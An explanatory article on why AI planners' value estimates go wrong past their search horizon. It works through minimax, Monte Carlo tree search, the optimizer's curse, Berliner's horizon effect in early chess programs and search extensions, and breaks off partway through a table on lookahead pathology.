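# How AI planners' value estimates become unreliable beyond their planning horizon

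## What a planner computes and what it has to estimate

An AI planner is a system that chooses an action by working out the consequences of possible actions some way ahead. Chess and Go programs are planners, as are many robot controllers and some language-model systems that compare several plans before committing to one. Hardly any planners can follow consequences to the end. The computation stops at some point, called the planning horizon, and the planner estimates the value of everything that would come later. If that estimate is poor, the planner can get every computed step right and still choose a bad action.

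The combination of lookahead and estimate is as old as the field. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces it from Alan Turing's 1950 chess algorithm, which looked two moves ahead, through Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Programs search because an estimate of a single position misses the effects of imminent captures and other tactics, as *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains. They still have to estimate, since the tree of continuations is far too large to search to the end.

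### States, values and trees

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as a chess position together with whose turn it is. An action leads from one state to another and may bring a reward, a number that can be positive or negative. The value of a state is the total reward expected from there on. Many planners reduce later rewards with a discount factor γ, a number below 1, by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. When each action has a single certain outcome, values obey a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Planners for chess and Go usually don't discount (γ = 1), and the only reward comes at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

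Value also depends on who acts afterwards. A winning endgame is worth +1 to a player who knows the technique and perhaps 0 to one who does not. A rule that picks an action in every state is called a policy, and strictly speaking, every value is the value of a state under some policy.

A search tree has the current state at its root, a branch for each action and a new state at the end of each branch. Game programmers measure its depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives an average of about 35 moves per chess position, so two plies lead to 1,225 positions, four to about 1.5 million and six to about 1.8 billion. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that provably cannot affect the result, cuts the six-ply figure to 85,749 if the program always examines the best move first. The number of positions still grows exponentially with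 depth, which makes a planning horizon unavoidable.

The search stops at some depth, and the states at its edge are the leaves. An evaluation function gives each leaf a value without further search. In classical chess programs it was a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Programmers tuned it for speed more than for accuracy. It works properly only in calm positions, so many programs first run a quiescence search, a short extra search of captures and other forcing moves. Marsland points out that the program then treats the leaf as if the game had ended there. The search handles the leaf's estimated value in the same way as the score for a checkmate, and the two differ only in size.

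### Minimax

Minimax is the standard rule for carrying leaf values back to the root in a two-player game. It assumes that each side picks its best move. All values are written from the first player's point of view, so the first player takes the maximum and the opponent takes the minimum.

Plaat works through a two-ply tree with three moves at the root and three replies to each. The leaf values are 6, 1 and 2 after the first move; 3, 4 and 2 after the second; and 1, 6 and 5 after the third. The opponent would choose the reply with the lowest value, so the backed-up values of the three moves are 1, 2 and 1. The root's value is the largest of these, 2, so the program plays the second move.

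The minimax rule is deliberately pessimistic. In Schmid's example, it chooses a chess move that wins a pawn against any reply over one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to a single one.

A position's backed-up value can differ a lot from its direct evaluation. In the same example, Plaat also gives every position a material count. The second move scores 7 on material if the search stops after one ply. If the search goes one ply deeper, its backed-up material value is 2, because the opponent has a reply that the shallower search didn't examine.

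The effect of a wrong leaf value depends on where the leaf is in the tree. Changing the 6 after the first move to 60 or 3 would have no effect, because the opponent would never choose that leaf. But suppose the 2 after the second move should be 0. The second move is then really worth 0, and the other two moves are each worth 1. This one error among nine leaves makes the program play the second move and report a value of 2, when it should play either of the others and report 1.

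### Monte Carlo tree search

Fixed-depth minimax spends as much effort on hopeless moves as on good ones. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2006, expands its tree where results look promising and averages the results. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS versions that use neural networks, describes the search as a loop of four steps.

1. Select: starting at the root, the program repeatedly moves to the child with the highest selection score, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
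2. Expand: it adds a new state to the tree at that point.
3. Evaluate: it obtains a value for the new state. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game and recorded who won. Later ones mostly use a value network, a neural network trained to act as the evaluation function.
4. Back up: it adds the result to the running total of every state on the path back to the root and raises each visit count by one.

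The usual selection score is the UCB1 formula, which gives child j the score

$$\frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where w_j is the number of wins found below the child, n_j the number of visits to it, n the number of visits to its parent and C a constant that sets how much the program explores. *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) gives √2 as the default. Suppose that the parent has had 100 visits, of which one move received 90 and won 60, while another received 10 and won 4. The first scores 0.67 + 0.32 = 0.99 and the second 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36. The next visit goes to the move with the worse record, because ten visits are too few to dismiss it. After some thousands of rounds the program plays the move with the most visits.

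Averaging takes longer than minimax to reflect a single strong reply. If a move allows the opponent ten replies, nine losing and one winning, minimax scores the move as a loss at once. The MCTS average starts near a 90% win rate and falls only as the selection rule, which at that node favors replies that are good for the opponent, sends more visits to the winning reply. Plaat notes that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who invented the method's standard form, proved that it converges to the minimax value. A real search has a time limit and may stop well before it converges.

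### How a value network gets its numbers

There are two basic ways to train a value network, and programs often mix them.

One method trains the network on game results. The program plays a large number of games, labels every position with the final result of its game, and adjusts the network's weights to move its output for each position towards the label. A single label can be badly wrong. For example, if White has a lost position at move 30 but wins because Black blunders at move 40, the position at move 30 is still labelled "White won". Over many similar positions, such chance results average out, and the network learns how games between players of that kind tend to end, which may differ from how they would end with best play.

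The other way trains the network on its own later estimates. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward R, temporal-difference learning applies the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

where α is a small learning rate. Say the network gives s a value of 0.5 and s′ a value of 0.8, there is no reward on the way, γ is 1 and α is 0.1. The value of s rises to 0.53. This needs no finished game, and it avoids much of the noise in the final result. But if the true value of s′ was 0.2, the update should have lowered s to 0.47, and the network has just copied an error one step backwards. Only real rewards can put it right, and the correction has to work its way back from wherever they occur. The approach is an old one: Samuel's checkers program already learned partly from its own later estimates.

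### The truncated estimate and its two errors

All of these planners, whatever their backup rule, put the same kind of sum together. Along a sequence of H steps that ends in state s_H, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, write it as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)$$

A planner values a plan by adding up H computed rewards, each discounted, and the leaf estimate $\hat V$, discounted by γ^H. A planner that stops after H steps and adds nothing is a special case that implicitly uses a leaf estimate of 0 everywhere.

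The sum can go wrong in two places. Put hats on everything that the planner predicts or estimates, and leave them off what would really happen if it carried out the same actions. The planner's figure minus the true one is then

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t(\hat r_t - r_t) + \gamma^H\,[V(\hat s_H) - V(s_H)]}_{\text{from model error}} \; + \; \underbrace{\gamma^H\,[\hat V(\hat s_H) - V(\hat s_H)]}_{\text{from leaf error}}$$

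Model error occurs when the planner predicts the wrong rewards or the wrong resulting state. Leaf error occurs when it misjudges the value of the state where its search stops. In chess and Go the rules are an exact model, so any error in the value estimate is leaf error. A robot or video-game agent that uses a learned model, meaning a trained predictor of what each action leads to, has both kinds of error.

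Sikchi and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on how much reward such a planner can lose compared with the best possible policy, with a separate term for each of the two errors. With a perfect model and a perfect search over action sequences, the loss is at most 2γ^H/(1 − γ^H) times the largest leaf error. For γ = 0.99, that is 198 times the leaf error when the planner looks one step ahead and about 19 times when it looks ten steps ahead. With γ = 1, as in chess, the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee. The model term instead grows with H. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the resulting error in value by H(H − 1)/2 times the model's one-step error, or 45 times at ten steps. The best rollout length for a learned model is therefore usually intermediate. These bounds cover the worst case, and typical losses can be much smaller. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a later paper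 on model-predictive control, restates Sikchi and colleagues' bound in the same form.

Leaf error can be large enough to make a planner choose the wrong action. For example, an action might lead to three steps worth +1 each and then a loss of 10 at step four, after which nothing more happens. A planner that looks three steps ahead, with no discount and a leaf estimate of 0, values this action at +3, but its true value is −7. The planner computed each of the three rewards correctly, so the whole difference of 10 is leaf error. It would choose this action over a safe alternative worth +2.

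Looking one step further would fix this case, but the planner would then miss a loss at step five. The problem is worse when the planner can postpone the loss, because the search will favour actions that delay it beyond the last step examined. The chess programmer Hans Berliner called this the horizon effect. A better evaluation function would also fix this case by giving the state after step three its correct value of −10.

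In a variation of this example, the planner looks four steps ahead, but its learned model predicts a reward of 0 at step four when the actual reward is −10. The planner again estimates a value of +3 when the true value is −7. This time the leaf estimate of 0 is correct, so improving the evaluation function would not fix the error.

### Three limits that share a name

Writers use "horizon" for at least three different limits, and the remedies differ.

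Search depth is the plain meaning: the number of steps or plies that the planner computes. More computing time pushes it outwards.

A learned model also stays accurate for only a limited number of steps. It predicts one step and uses that prediction as the next input, so each error carries into later predictions. For this reason, *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes models that predict several steps at once. A planner can run a model for fifty steps even if the predictions stopped resembling the world after fifteen. More computing time then only adds more inaccurate steps, so the planner needs a better model or an earlier stopping point.

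The range of situations and outcomes seen in training is harder to spot because it isn't measured in steps. Even a leaf one ply from the root can lie outside it. If no training game contained a certain kind of loss, a value network is unlikely to predict one, which could easily explain the 0 at the leaf in the example. Planning can also create such gaps. Sikchi and colleagues observe that their value function learns about one policy, while the planner follows another because it searches for something better. The two policies therefore favour different states and actions. They call this actor divergence, and they reduce it by keeping the planner's choices close to the policy the value function learned about.

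### Why errors at the edge do not cancel

A search may evaluate thousands of leaves, overestimating some and underestimating others. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate, which tends to be one it has overestimated. The errors would cancel out if it averaged over its options instead.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let n options all have a true value of 0, and let each estimate be off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased. The expected value of the highest one is

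$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\phi(x)\,dx$$

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of the standard normal; *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula. The integral comes to about 0.56 for 2 options, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. A planner that compares a hundred equally worthless plans will on average report that the best of them is worth two and a half standard deviations of its own noise.

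Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. In its example with three options, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they lie two apart. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. The original paper understated the last two as 0.22 and 0.05, an error they traced to their simulation.

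Estimates are most inflated when the options are equally good, but then it makes no difference which one the planner takes. Inflation can lead to bad decisions when many uncertain options compete with one the planner knows well. If a planner chooses among ten worthless options, each estimated with a noise of 1, and a safe option that it correctly values at exactly 1, the highest of the ten noisy estimates will exceed the safe option's value about 82% of the time, and the planner will pick a worthless option.

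In a two-player game, the search assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest estimated value for the planner, which pushes values down. With ten moves, ten replies to each, and every true value 0, the backed-up value at the root is typically about 0.7 standard deviations too low, although the chosen move is still the one with the most favourable errors. Real errors are also seldom independent, because neighbouring positions share features and the evaluation function tends to misjudge them together. If it overrates all leaves by the same amount, the ranking is unchanged and only the reported value is wrong. The figure of 2.51 therefore probably overstates the effect for a hundred similar plans.

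Training can make the bias permanent. Some methods, such as Q-learning, use a training target that also contains a maximum over estimates. The overestimate then becomes part of the value function, and the planner later uses it as a leaf value. Sikchi and colleagues list overestimation first among the known sources of error in learned values.

The textbook correction is to pull every estimate towards the average before comparing them. If true values vary across options with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², each estimate should keep only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its distance from the mean. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the idea, notes that Smith and Winkler and an article published the following year both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this kind of shrinking. If the noise differs between options, the correction can change which option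 is chosen as well as its estimated value, because the least certain estimate shrinks most. The correction requires a value for σ at each leaf, but an ordinary evaluation function returns an estimate without its likely error.

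## Chess programs of the 1970s and the horizon effect

In the late 1960s Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt and colleagues wrote at MIT, played in human tournaments and earned a class C rating, just below the median for tournament players. By 1973 no program had held a higher rating for long. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who was working on a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, took this as a sign that the standard design was near its limit. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he claimed that nobody could extend programs of this design to master level, and he described the horizon effect, which he saw as a basic fault in them.

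Other programmers had already run into the fault. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes Gary Boos, who in 1971 called it the "Ostrich Effect" and noted that it affected even Chess 3.0, Northwestern University's program. Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gave the first detailed account of its causes. The thesis's first chapter is a revision of the earlier paper.

The best programs of the time searched about five plies and then applied an evaluation function to each leaf. Berliner argued that the program chooses its move using only these evaluations, so "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist" for that choice. If a bishop is certain to be captured on the seventh ply and the evaluation function cannot detect that it is trapped, the program counts it as safe.

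Random errors already make a search favour lines that it overrates. The horizon effect is worse because the search also controls which position it evaluates at the leaf, and it scores any move that delays a loss past the leaf as if the move had prevented the loss.

### Quiescence search

Berliner begins with a crude case in which White is a rook behind and can take a rook with the queen, but Black can then take the queen. A one-ply search that only counts material stops after White's capture and scores the position as level. It chooses the capture because every other move leaves White a rook down. On the usual scale (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), the search scores the capture at 0, but White ends up at −9, when an ordinary move would have kept the score at −5.

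The standard remedy is quiescence search. In its simplest form, limited to captures, it works like this:

```
quiesce(position):
    best = evaluate(position)          # "stand pat": make no capture
    for each capture by the side to move:
        value = -quiesce(position after the capture)
        if value > best:
            best = value
    return best
```

The function scores a position for the side to move, and the minus sign converts the opponent's score into a score for that side. After White's queen takes the rook, it is Black's turn and the evaluation is 0. Capturing the queen is worth 9 to Black, so the function returns 9 and the main search records −9 for White. Real programs also apply alpha-beta pruning to the captures.

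The first line of the function is the stand-pat option. Captures in chess are optional, so the side to move can keep the present score instead. Suppose the position is level and the only available capture is a queen taking a defended pawn, which wins 1 point and loses 9. Without the stand-pat option, the function would value this level position at −8. Berliner describes the same rule, saying that a program should accept the result of the captures only if it leaves the side that starts them better off.

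Restricting the extra search to captures keeps it small. Each capture removes a piece, and only 30 of the 32 pieces can leave the board, so every sequence of captures must end. If the program also allowed quiet moves, it would start another full search from every leaf, with no natural place to stop. Marsland writes that the search should ideally include some checks and advances by pawns close to promotion, but that many programs examined these only in simple endgames. Some commercial programs skipped the extra search and calculated the outcome of each exchange directly.

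Quiescence search does not examine strong quiet moves, such as a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) or a threat of mate. Its stand-pat option also assumes that the side to move has some quiet move that keeps the score where it is. That assumption fails when the opponent has forked two pieces, when an attacked piece has no safe square, and in zugzwang, where every available move makes the position worse. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, noted that no theory existed for deciding which moves to include in the search.

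Berliner thought the deeper flaw was that such a program searches under two sets of rules. It considers quiet moves as well as captures up to the depth limit, but only captures beyond it. If the program can delay a problem past the limit, it may no longer examine the move that would expose the problem.

### A trapped bishop

In Berliner's main example, White is to move and the search is three plies deep. He used the old descriptive notation, in which P-K5 means "pawn to the fifth square of the king's file". *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the same moves in modern notation, which names each square by a file from a to h and a rank from 1 to 8. Pawn moves have no piece letter, N stands for knight, x marks a capture and three dots mark a move by Black.

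A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but a second black pawn then advances to c4 and traps it. The three-ply search examines 1.Bb3 c4 followed by any White reply, and the quiescence search then finds that a pawn takes the bishop. So the program looks for a better move.

The program examines 1.e5, a pawn push that attacks a black knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn with 1...dxe5. White then plays 2.Bb3, the last of the three plies. The quiescence search looks at Black's captures from there, but none of them wins the bishop. The pawn move 2...c4 does win it, but the search misses this move because it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the line as losing one pawn with the bishop safe, and plays 1.e5.

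After Black takes the pawn, the bishop is still under attack. The search now covers 2.Bb3 c4 and the loss that follows, so the retreat no longer looks safe. Berliner expects the program to play 2.Rxd7 next, which gives up a rook for a black bishop. After 2...Nxd7 3.Bb3 the search stops again just before ...c4. Trading a rook for a bishop loses 2 points and losing the white bishop would lose 3, so the program again rates the sacrifice as the smaller loss.

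The margin at this second step is thin. White can take the pawn on c4 with the doomed bishop, which reduces the net loss to 2 points as well, so smaller terms in the evaluation would decide. In the full sequence, White loses a pawn, the difference between a rook and a bishop, and then the bishop, when it could have lost only the bishop. That is twice as much on the usual scale, if White gets nothing for the bishop in either case. Berliner had watched programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

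He called this the negative horizon effect, in which the program responds to an unavoidable loss with diversions that only delay it, though each looks worthwhile by the program's calculation. In a forum post, *Re: What is horizon effect?*, Robert Hyatt (2006), one of the programmers of Cray Blitz, the 1983 computer world champion, recalls a famous tournament game in which a program had won a piece and was about to lose it back. It gave up a pawn to postpone the loss, since giving up 1 point to keep 3 looked like a gain of 2. On the next move it faced the same choice, and because its calculation did not count the pawn it had already given up, it gave up another. Eventually it ran out of pawns and lost the piece anyway.

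Marsland gives an example, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which even eight plies may be too few. White's bishop on a1 attacks Black's queen on g7 along the long diagonal, and the queen can't leave the diagonal because its own king stands behind it on h8. Black can at best get the bishop for the queen, a net loss of 6 points. But Black also has four pawns that can step onto the diagonal, on b2, c3, d4 and e5, and the bishop can take them one at a time, which uses up eight plies. The bishop still attacks the queen after that, but it is Black's turn, and the stand-pat option scores the position as if the queen could get away. Losing four pawns then looks better than losing 6 points.

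People who understood the fault could provoke it. Friedel, who first published his article in a German magazine in 1983, tested commercial chess computers on a position in which a black knight is stranded in the corner on h1. If White takes it, Black's king advances and Black's pawns win. White does better with 1.Kf3, which leaves the knight where it is. One popular machine, the CC Sensory 9 on its third level, could then have won by advancing its king with 1...Ke5. But its search showed that White would reply 2.Kg2 and win the knight. It played 1...c4 instead, which gave away a pawn and pushed the loss of the knight beyond its search depth. Two moves later it gave away another pawn for the same reason, and the game was a draw. If White had taken the knight at once, the machine would have had no loss to postpone and would have played the winning moves.

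### Gains that come too early or do not last

Programmers had noticed the delaying moves before Berliner wrote about them, but he thought programmers had largely overlooked the opposite case, in which the program goes after a gain. He called this the positive horizon effect and used the name for two different mistakes.

In the first, the gain isn't real. White has a knight that would stand very well on e5, in the centre of the board, but Black can always drive it away by moving a pawn to d6. A five-ply search handles an immediate 1.Ne5 correctly, since it covers the pawn move and the knight's retreat. But White can first exchange a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and put the knight on e5 on the fifth. The pawn move to d6 would come on the sixth. The quiescence search leaves it out because it isn't a capture, so the evaluation function counts the knight on e5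 as an advantage for White.

The program therefore starts with the pawn exchange. After Black's reply the search extends two plies further into the game and finds that the knight cannot stay on e5, but White has already committed itself to an exchange that it had no other reason to make. No material has changed hands unfavourably and nothing looks like a blunder. The program has simply made a decision for a reason that was false. (Berliner's labels overlap here. His definition of the negative effect also mentions making an unachievable result appear achievable.)

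The second mistake is to take a real gain in a poor form. In Berliner's example, which uses a three-ply search, the gain is control of the h-file, the column at the right-hand edge of the board from White's side. Rooks are strong on an open file, which has no pawns. White can open the h-file at any time with a pawn capture that gives check, and Black cannot prevent it. A good player would first put a rook on h1 and save the capture for later.

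The program captures first. Black recaptures, White plays the rook to h1, and the search ends with White controlling the open file, just before Black can contest it with a rook to h8. If the program considers 1.Rh1 instead, Black can play 1...Rh8 within the three plies. When White then captures with check, the quiescence search adds the recapture, and the leaf shows a contested file. The better plan therefore gets the lower score. This plan is better because White can still wait, for example by playing the rook to h2 to make room for the other rook behind it, but the evaluation adds nothing for keeping that option open.

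Berliner mentions that players have a rule for this, which is not to open a file until they are ready to use it. He doubts the rule would be easy to program, because deciding when they are ready takes judgement about the particular position, and even good players get it wrong.

In another three-ply example, White has a pawn on d6, two steps from becoming a queen. The program pushes the pawn to d7 at once. Black must take it with a knight to stop it, and White's own knight recaptures. This wins a knight for a pawn, a gain of 2, but White may then have to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. White could instead have moved the bishop to e5 and then to d4, after which Black can no longer give up the knight for the pawn, and the pawn becomes a queen for a gain of 8. The promotion comes on White's fourth move at the earliest, which is the seventh ply, so even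 a five-ply search would miss it, as Berliner notes.

A program that searched two or four plies deeper would get this position right. Berliner nevertheless attributed the second mistake more to missing knowledge than to the search. He wrote that the program should have treated the pawn as money in the bank and surveyed the ways of spending it before choosing one. An evaluation function that only counts what is on the board at the leaf always favours spending the pawn immediately.

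### Searching some lines further

Mac Hack had two ways of looking past its normal depth. One was to continue wherever pieces were still under attack, rather than stopping after the usual six or so plies, according to a recollection by Lawrence Krakauer reproduced on Chessprogramming Wiki. The program then had to compare evaluations from different depths, which caused difficulties, but this worked better than evaluating a position in the middle of an exchange.

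Greenblatt's other device was meant to counter the horizon effect directly, and the Northwestern group used it too. The program extended each new best line by two plies to check whether its advantage lasted. In the bishop example, 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 becomes the new best line. The extension adds 2...c4 and a move by White. The quiescence search then finds the capture of the bishop, and the program rejects 1.e5.

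One extra ply would not have been enough, because after 2...c4 it is White's turn, and the bishop would still be counted as safe if White stood pat. The threat shows only after White has had to move and has failed to rescue the bishop. The device takes little computation because it applies only to lines that are about to become the program's choice. But it can detect only a threat that takes one move to carry out. If Black needs two quiet moves to trap the piece, the extended line ends too early, as the original did. Berliner thought that programmers had failed to notice this because their programs played at a level where two-move threats were rare and other mistakes did far more damage.

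Later programs extended lines inside the search itself. Hyatt identifies checks and captures as the two most common delaying moves, because the opponent has to answer them. Suppose White's queen is trapped. Each check White gives delays the queen's capture by two plies, the check and Black's reply. Two checks use up four plies of a five-ply search and push the capture beyond it. A check extension adds one ply to the search for every check, so the two checks and their replies use only two of the five plies, which leaves three in which to find the loss of the queen.

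The recapture extension does the same for exchanges. A side that is about to lose its queen can take a bishop with a rook and create a new threat, and the opponent has to use a ply to take the rook. The extension makes up for that ply by searching one ply deeper.

Both rules halve the number of plies that a delay uses up, so a long enough series of checks can still exhaust the search. They also apply only to the kinds of move that programmers anticipated. In the bishop example, the exchange on d7 would trigger a recapture extension, but 1.e5 dxe5 would not, since the push is not a check and Black's capture is not a recapture. The rules also do not apply to the four pawns in Kaindl's position, because White's bishop is not recapturing when it takes them.

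In *Singular Extensions* (1990), Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu proposed a rule that doesn't depend on a list of move types. When the search finds the best move in a position, it checks whether any alternative comes within a set margin of that move's score. If none does, the move is singular, and the program searches it one ply deeper. Recaptures and escapes from check are often singular, as are other forced replies that aren't on any list. The rule suits the horizon effect because a delaying move works only if the opponent has to respond to it.

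The rule requires extra computation because the program must search the alternatives well enough to show that they are worse. It doesn't extend the search when the opponent has two good replies, since neither is singular, and it can't apply to a move that the search never examines. The program therefore misses a quiet winning move just past the last ply unless a forced move earlier in the line has triggered an extension.

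The measured benefit of singular extensions depends heavily on which other search rules the program uses. Beal and Smith (1995) tested several extension rules, alone and in combination, on a fixed set of positions and counted the positions that the program had to search. Singular extensions helped strongly when added to a plain fixed-depth search, but they made the program less efficient when it already had check extensions, recapture extensions and null moves. (A null-move search lets one side pass, and skips the line if that side's position is still good enough.) The most likely explanation is that the simpler rules already extend most of the lines that matter, so the extra searching adds little. A count of positions searched on a test set also does not directly measure a gain in playing strength, which depends on how often such test positions arise in games.

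Anantharaman (1991) tested a longer list of extension rules in Deep Thought, a chess machine that he, Campbell, Hsu and others had built at Carnegie Mellon. An older version of the machine had earned a United States Chess Federation rating of 2551 against human players. That version lacked some of the rules and owed its rating partly to special-purpose hardware, so the rating doesn't measure how much any one extension contributed.

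### Berliner's forecast

Berliner regarded the two-ply extension as a stopgap and wrote that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the effect adequately. However deep a program searches, someone can construct a position in which the decisive move comes just beyond that depth. He wanted a search with no fixed depth limit, in which the program would stop at a position only when every term in its evaluation function had settled, not just the material count. If the function penalised a bishop shut in by its own pawns, for instance, the program would have to find out whether the bishop could get free before stopping.

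Such a search has to end by itself, and Berliner stated the condition for this. If P(i) is the probability that the program examines i continuations from a position, the average number of continuations must be below one:

$$\sum_i i\,P(i) < 1$$

If each position has an average of 0.8 successors, for example, the expected number of positions in the whole tree is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the average is above one, the tree can grow without limit. He conceded that the search would still need some practical limit on depth or time and that some error would remain, but he expected the error to be far smaller.

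His forecast rested largely on how long deeper searches took. Searching two plies deeper took a program of the time about 20 times as long. In his experience, a master had to look at least 14 plies ahead at least once a game, and at that rate, going from 5 plies to 14 would take about 700,000 times as long. He also showed a combination by a former world champion that begins with a queen sacrifice and ends in mate on the 19th ply, and argued that programs that examined ten or more moves in every position would never find it. He proposed doing perhaps ten times as much work on each position and examining no more than 5,000 positions. Reaching 14 plies within that limit requires examining fewer than 1.9 continuations per position, while the leading programs examined the equivalent of 5 or 6.

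CAPS-II, the program Berliner wrote for his thesis, regularly searched to 10 plies with between 1.5 and 3 continuations per position. It solved some deep tactical problems that other programs could not, but it also failed on some problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved. Berliner said plainly that it did not play a good complete game.

The forecast was wrong within ten years. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built with special chess hardware, earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983. This won them $5,000 from the Fredkin Prize, a fund that Marsland notes Berliner himself administered. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Berliner led the development of Hitech at Carnegie Mellon in 1985 with Carl Ebeling and Murray Campbell. Hitech generated moves with custom chips and shared first place in the 1986 computer world championship. Deep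 Thought passed a rating of 2500 in 1989. By about 1990, according to *ComputerChess History*, even shop-bought machines played at master level. Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

These machines kept the parts that Berliner had criticised. They searched to a limited depth, ran a quiescence search and applied an evaluation function to the leaves. Their hardware was new and search extensions had made the depth limit less rigid, but both are ways of extending the design, and Berliner had claimed that nobody could extend it that far.

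Part of the mistake was to assume that searching deeper required too much computation to be practical. If two more plies take 20 times the work, a machine that is 400 times faster gains four plies, and computers did speed up by that much. Berliner had also taken the tournaments of the early 1970s as proof that programs which examined only selected moves beat those that examined all of them, but later results contradicted this. In 1980 Belle beat Chaos, one of the last selective programs, in a play-off for the computer world championship. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence to that date that depth could make up for a lack of knowledge. The Cray Blitz team stopped selecting moves once it had a faster computer, because the time saved had often not been worth the risk of discarding a good move.

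The argument from long combinations was also weaker than it looked. Berliner claimed only that a program must be able to follow some lines to 14 plies, not that it must search every line that far. Extensions let a program do this for forced sequences. In his 19-ply example, White's first eight moves are all checks. A check extension adds one ply for each check, so a search with a nominal depth of about 11 plies would reach the mate.

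His other claim, that moving the horizon does not remove the effect, has held up much better. In 1991, when Deep Thought was already playing at grandmaster strength, Marsland still described the horizon effect as an unresolved defect in all programs. Hyatt wrote in 2006 that the effect was still there, but much less obvious than in the 1970s, when programs searched 4 or 5 plies.

The bishop example suggests why searching deeper reduces the horizon effect without eliminating it. Each diversion delays the loss by two plies, so one is enough to hide it from a three-ply search, but hiding it from a nine-ply search takes four in a row. If each diversion loses a pawn, the program would have to give up four pawns to save a bishop worth three, so it will let the bishop go. This limit doesn't apply to diversions that lose no material, such as harmless checks, and a program can still give up many pawns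 to avoid a loss as large as a queen.

Programmers disagreed about what to do about the horizon effect. In a 1998 exchange preserved on Chessprogramming Wiki, Hyatt remarked with a smile that little could be done except to get faster. Amir Ban, another chess programmer, replied that exposure to the effect usually limited a program's strength more than its search depth did. He thought searching everything a little deeper was a poor way to reduce the damage.

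## Artificial game trees in which deeper search gives worse decisions

Searching deeper can make a program's decisions worse. Dana Nau, in a 1979 doctoral thesis at Duke University, and Donald Beal, in a 1980 paper, independently analysed how minimax affects random errors in an evaluation function. In their models, a program that searches deeper chooses worse moves unless it can search to the end of the game. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. Almost twenty years later, Hyatt and Ban disagreed about how much deeper search helps against the horizon effect, but both assumed that it helps.

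Chess programs, by contrast, kept improving with deeper search, though by less with each extra ply. Much of the later research is therefore about what the models had left out.

### How minimax amplifies errors

In the simplest model, every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the side to move. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, and won otherwise. Suppose each position at one level of the tree is independently lost with probability ℓ. A position one level up is then lost with probability (1 − ℓ)². This probability stays the same from level to level only if ℓ = (1 − ℓ)², which gives ℓ = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. From any other starting value, the levels soon consist almost entirely of won positions or almost entirely of lost ones, and the players have little left to decide.

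The evaluation function labels each leaf as won or lost, and its errors are independent from leaf to leaf. Let p be the probability that it labels a lost leaf as won, and q the probability that it labels a won leaf as lost.

Both moves from a lost position lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The position looks won if either of these looks lost, so one ply up

$$p' = 1-(1-q)^2$$

Won positions come in two kinds. A fraction ℓ²/(1 − ℓ) = 23.6% of them have two winning moves, and the other 76.4% have only one. If both moves win, the position looks lost only when the evaluation function gets both resulting positions wrong, which has probability p². If only one wins, the function must get that one wrong and the other one right. Together this gives

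$$q' = 0.236\,p^2 + 0.764\,p(1-q)$$

If p = q = 10%, then one ply up, a lost position looks won with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and a won position looks lost with probability 0.236 × 0.01 + 0.764 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.1%. Since 38.2% of positions are lost, the overall error is 0.382 × 19% + 0.618 × 7.1% = 11.7%. Putting 19% and 7.1% back into the formulas gives the values for the next ply, and so on.

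| Plies searched | p | q | Overall error | Correct choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 81.0% |

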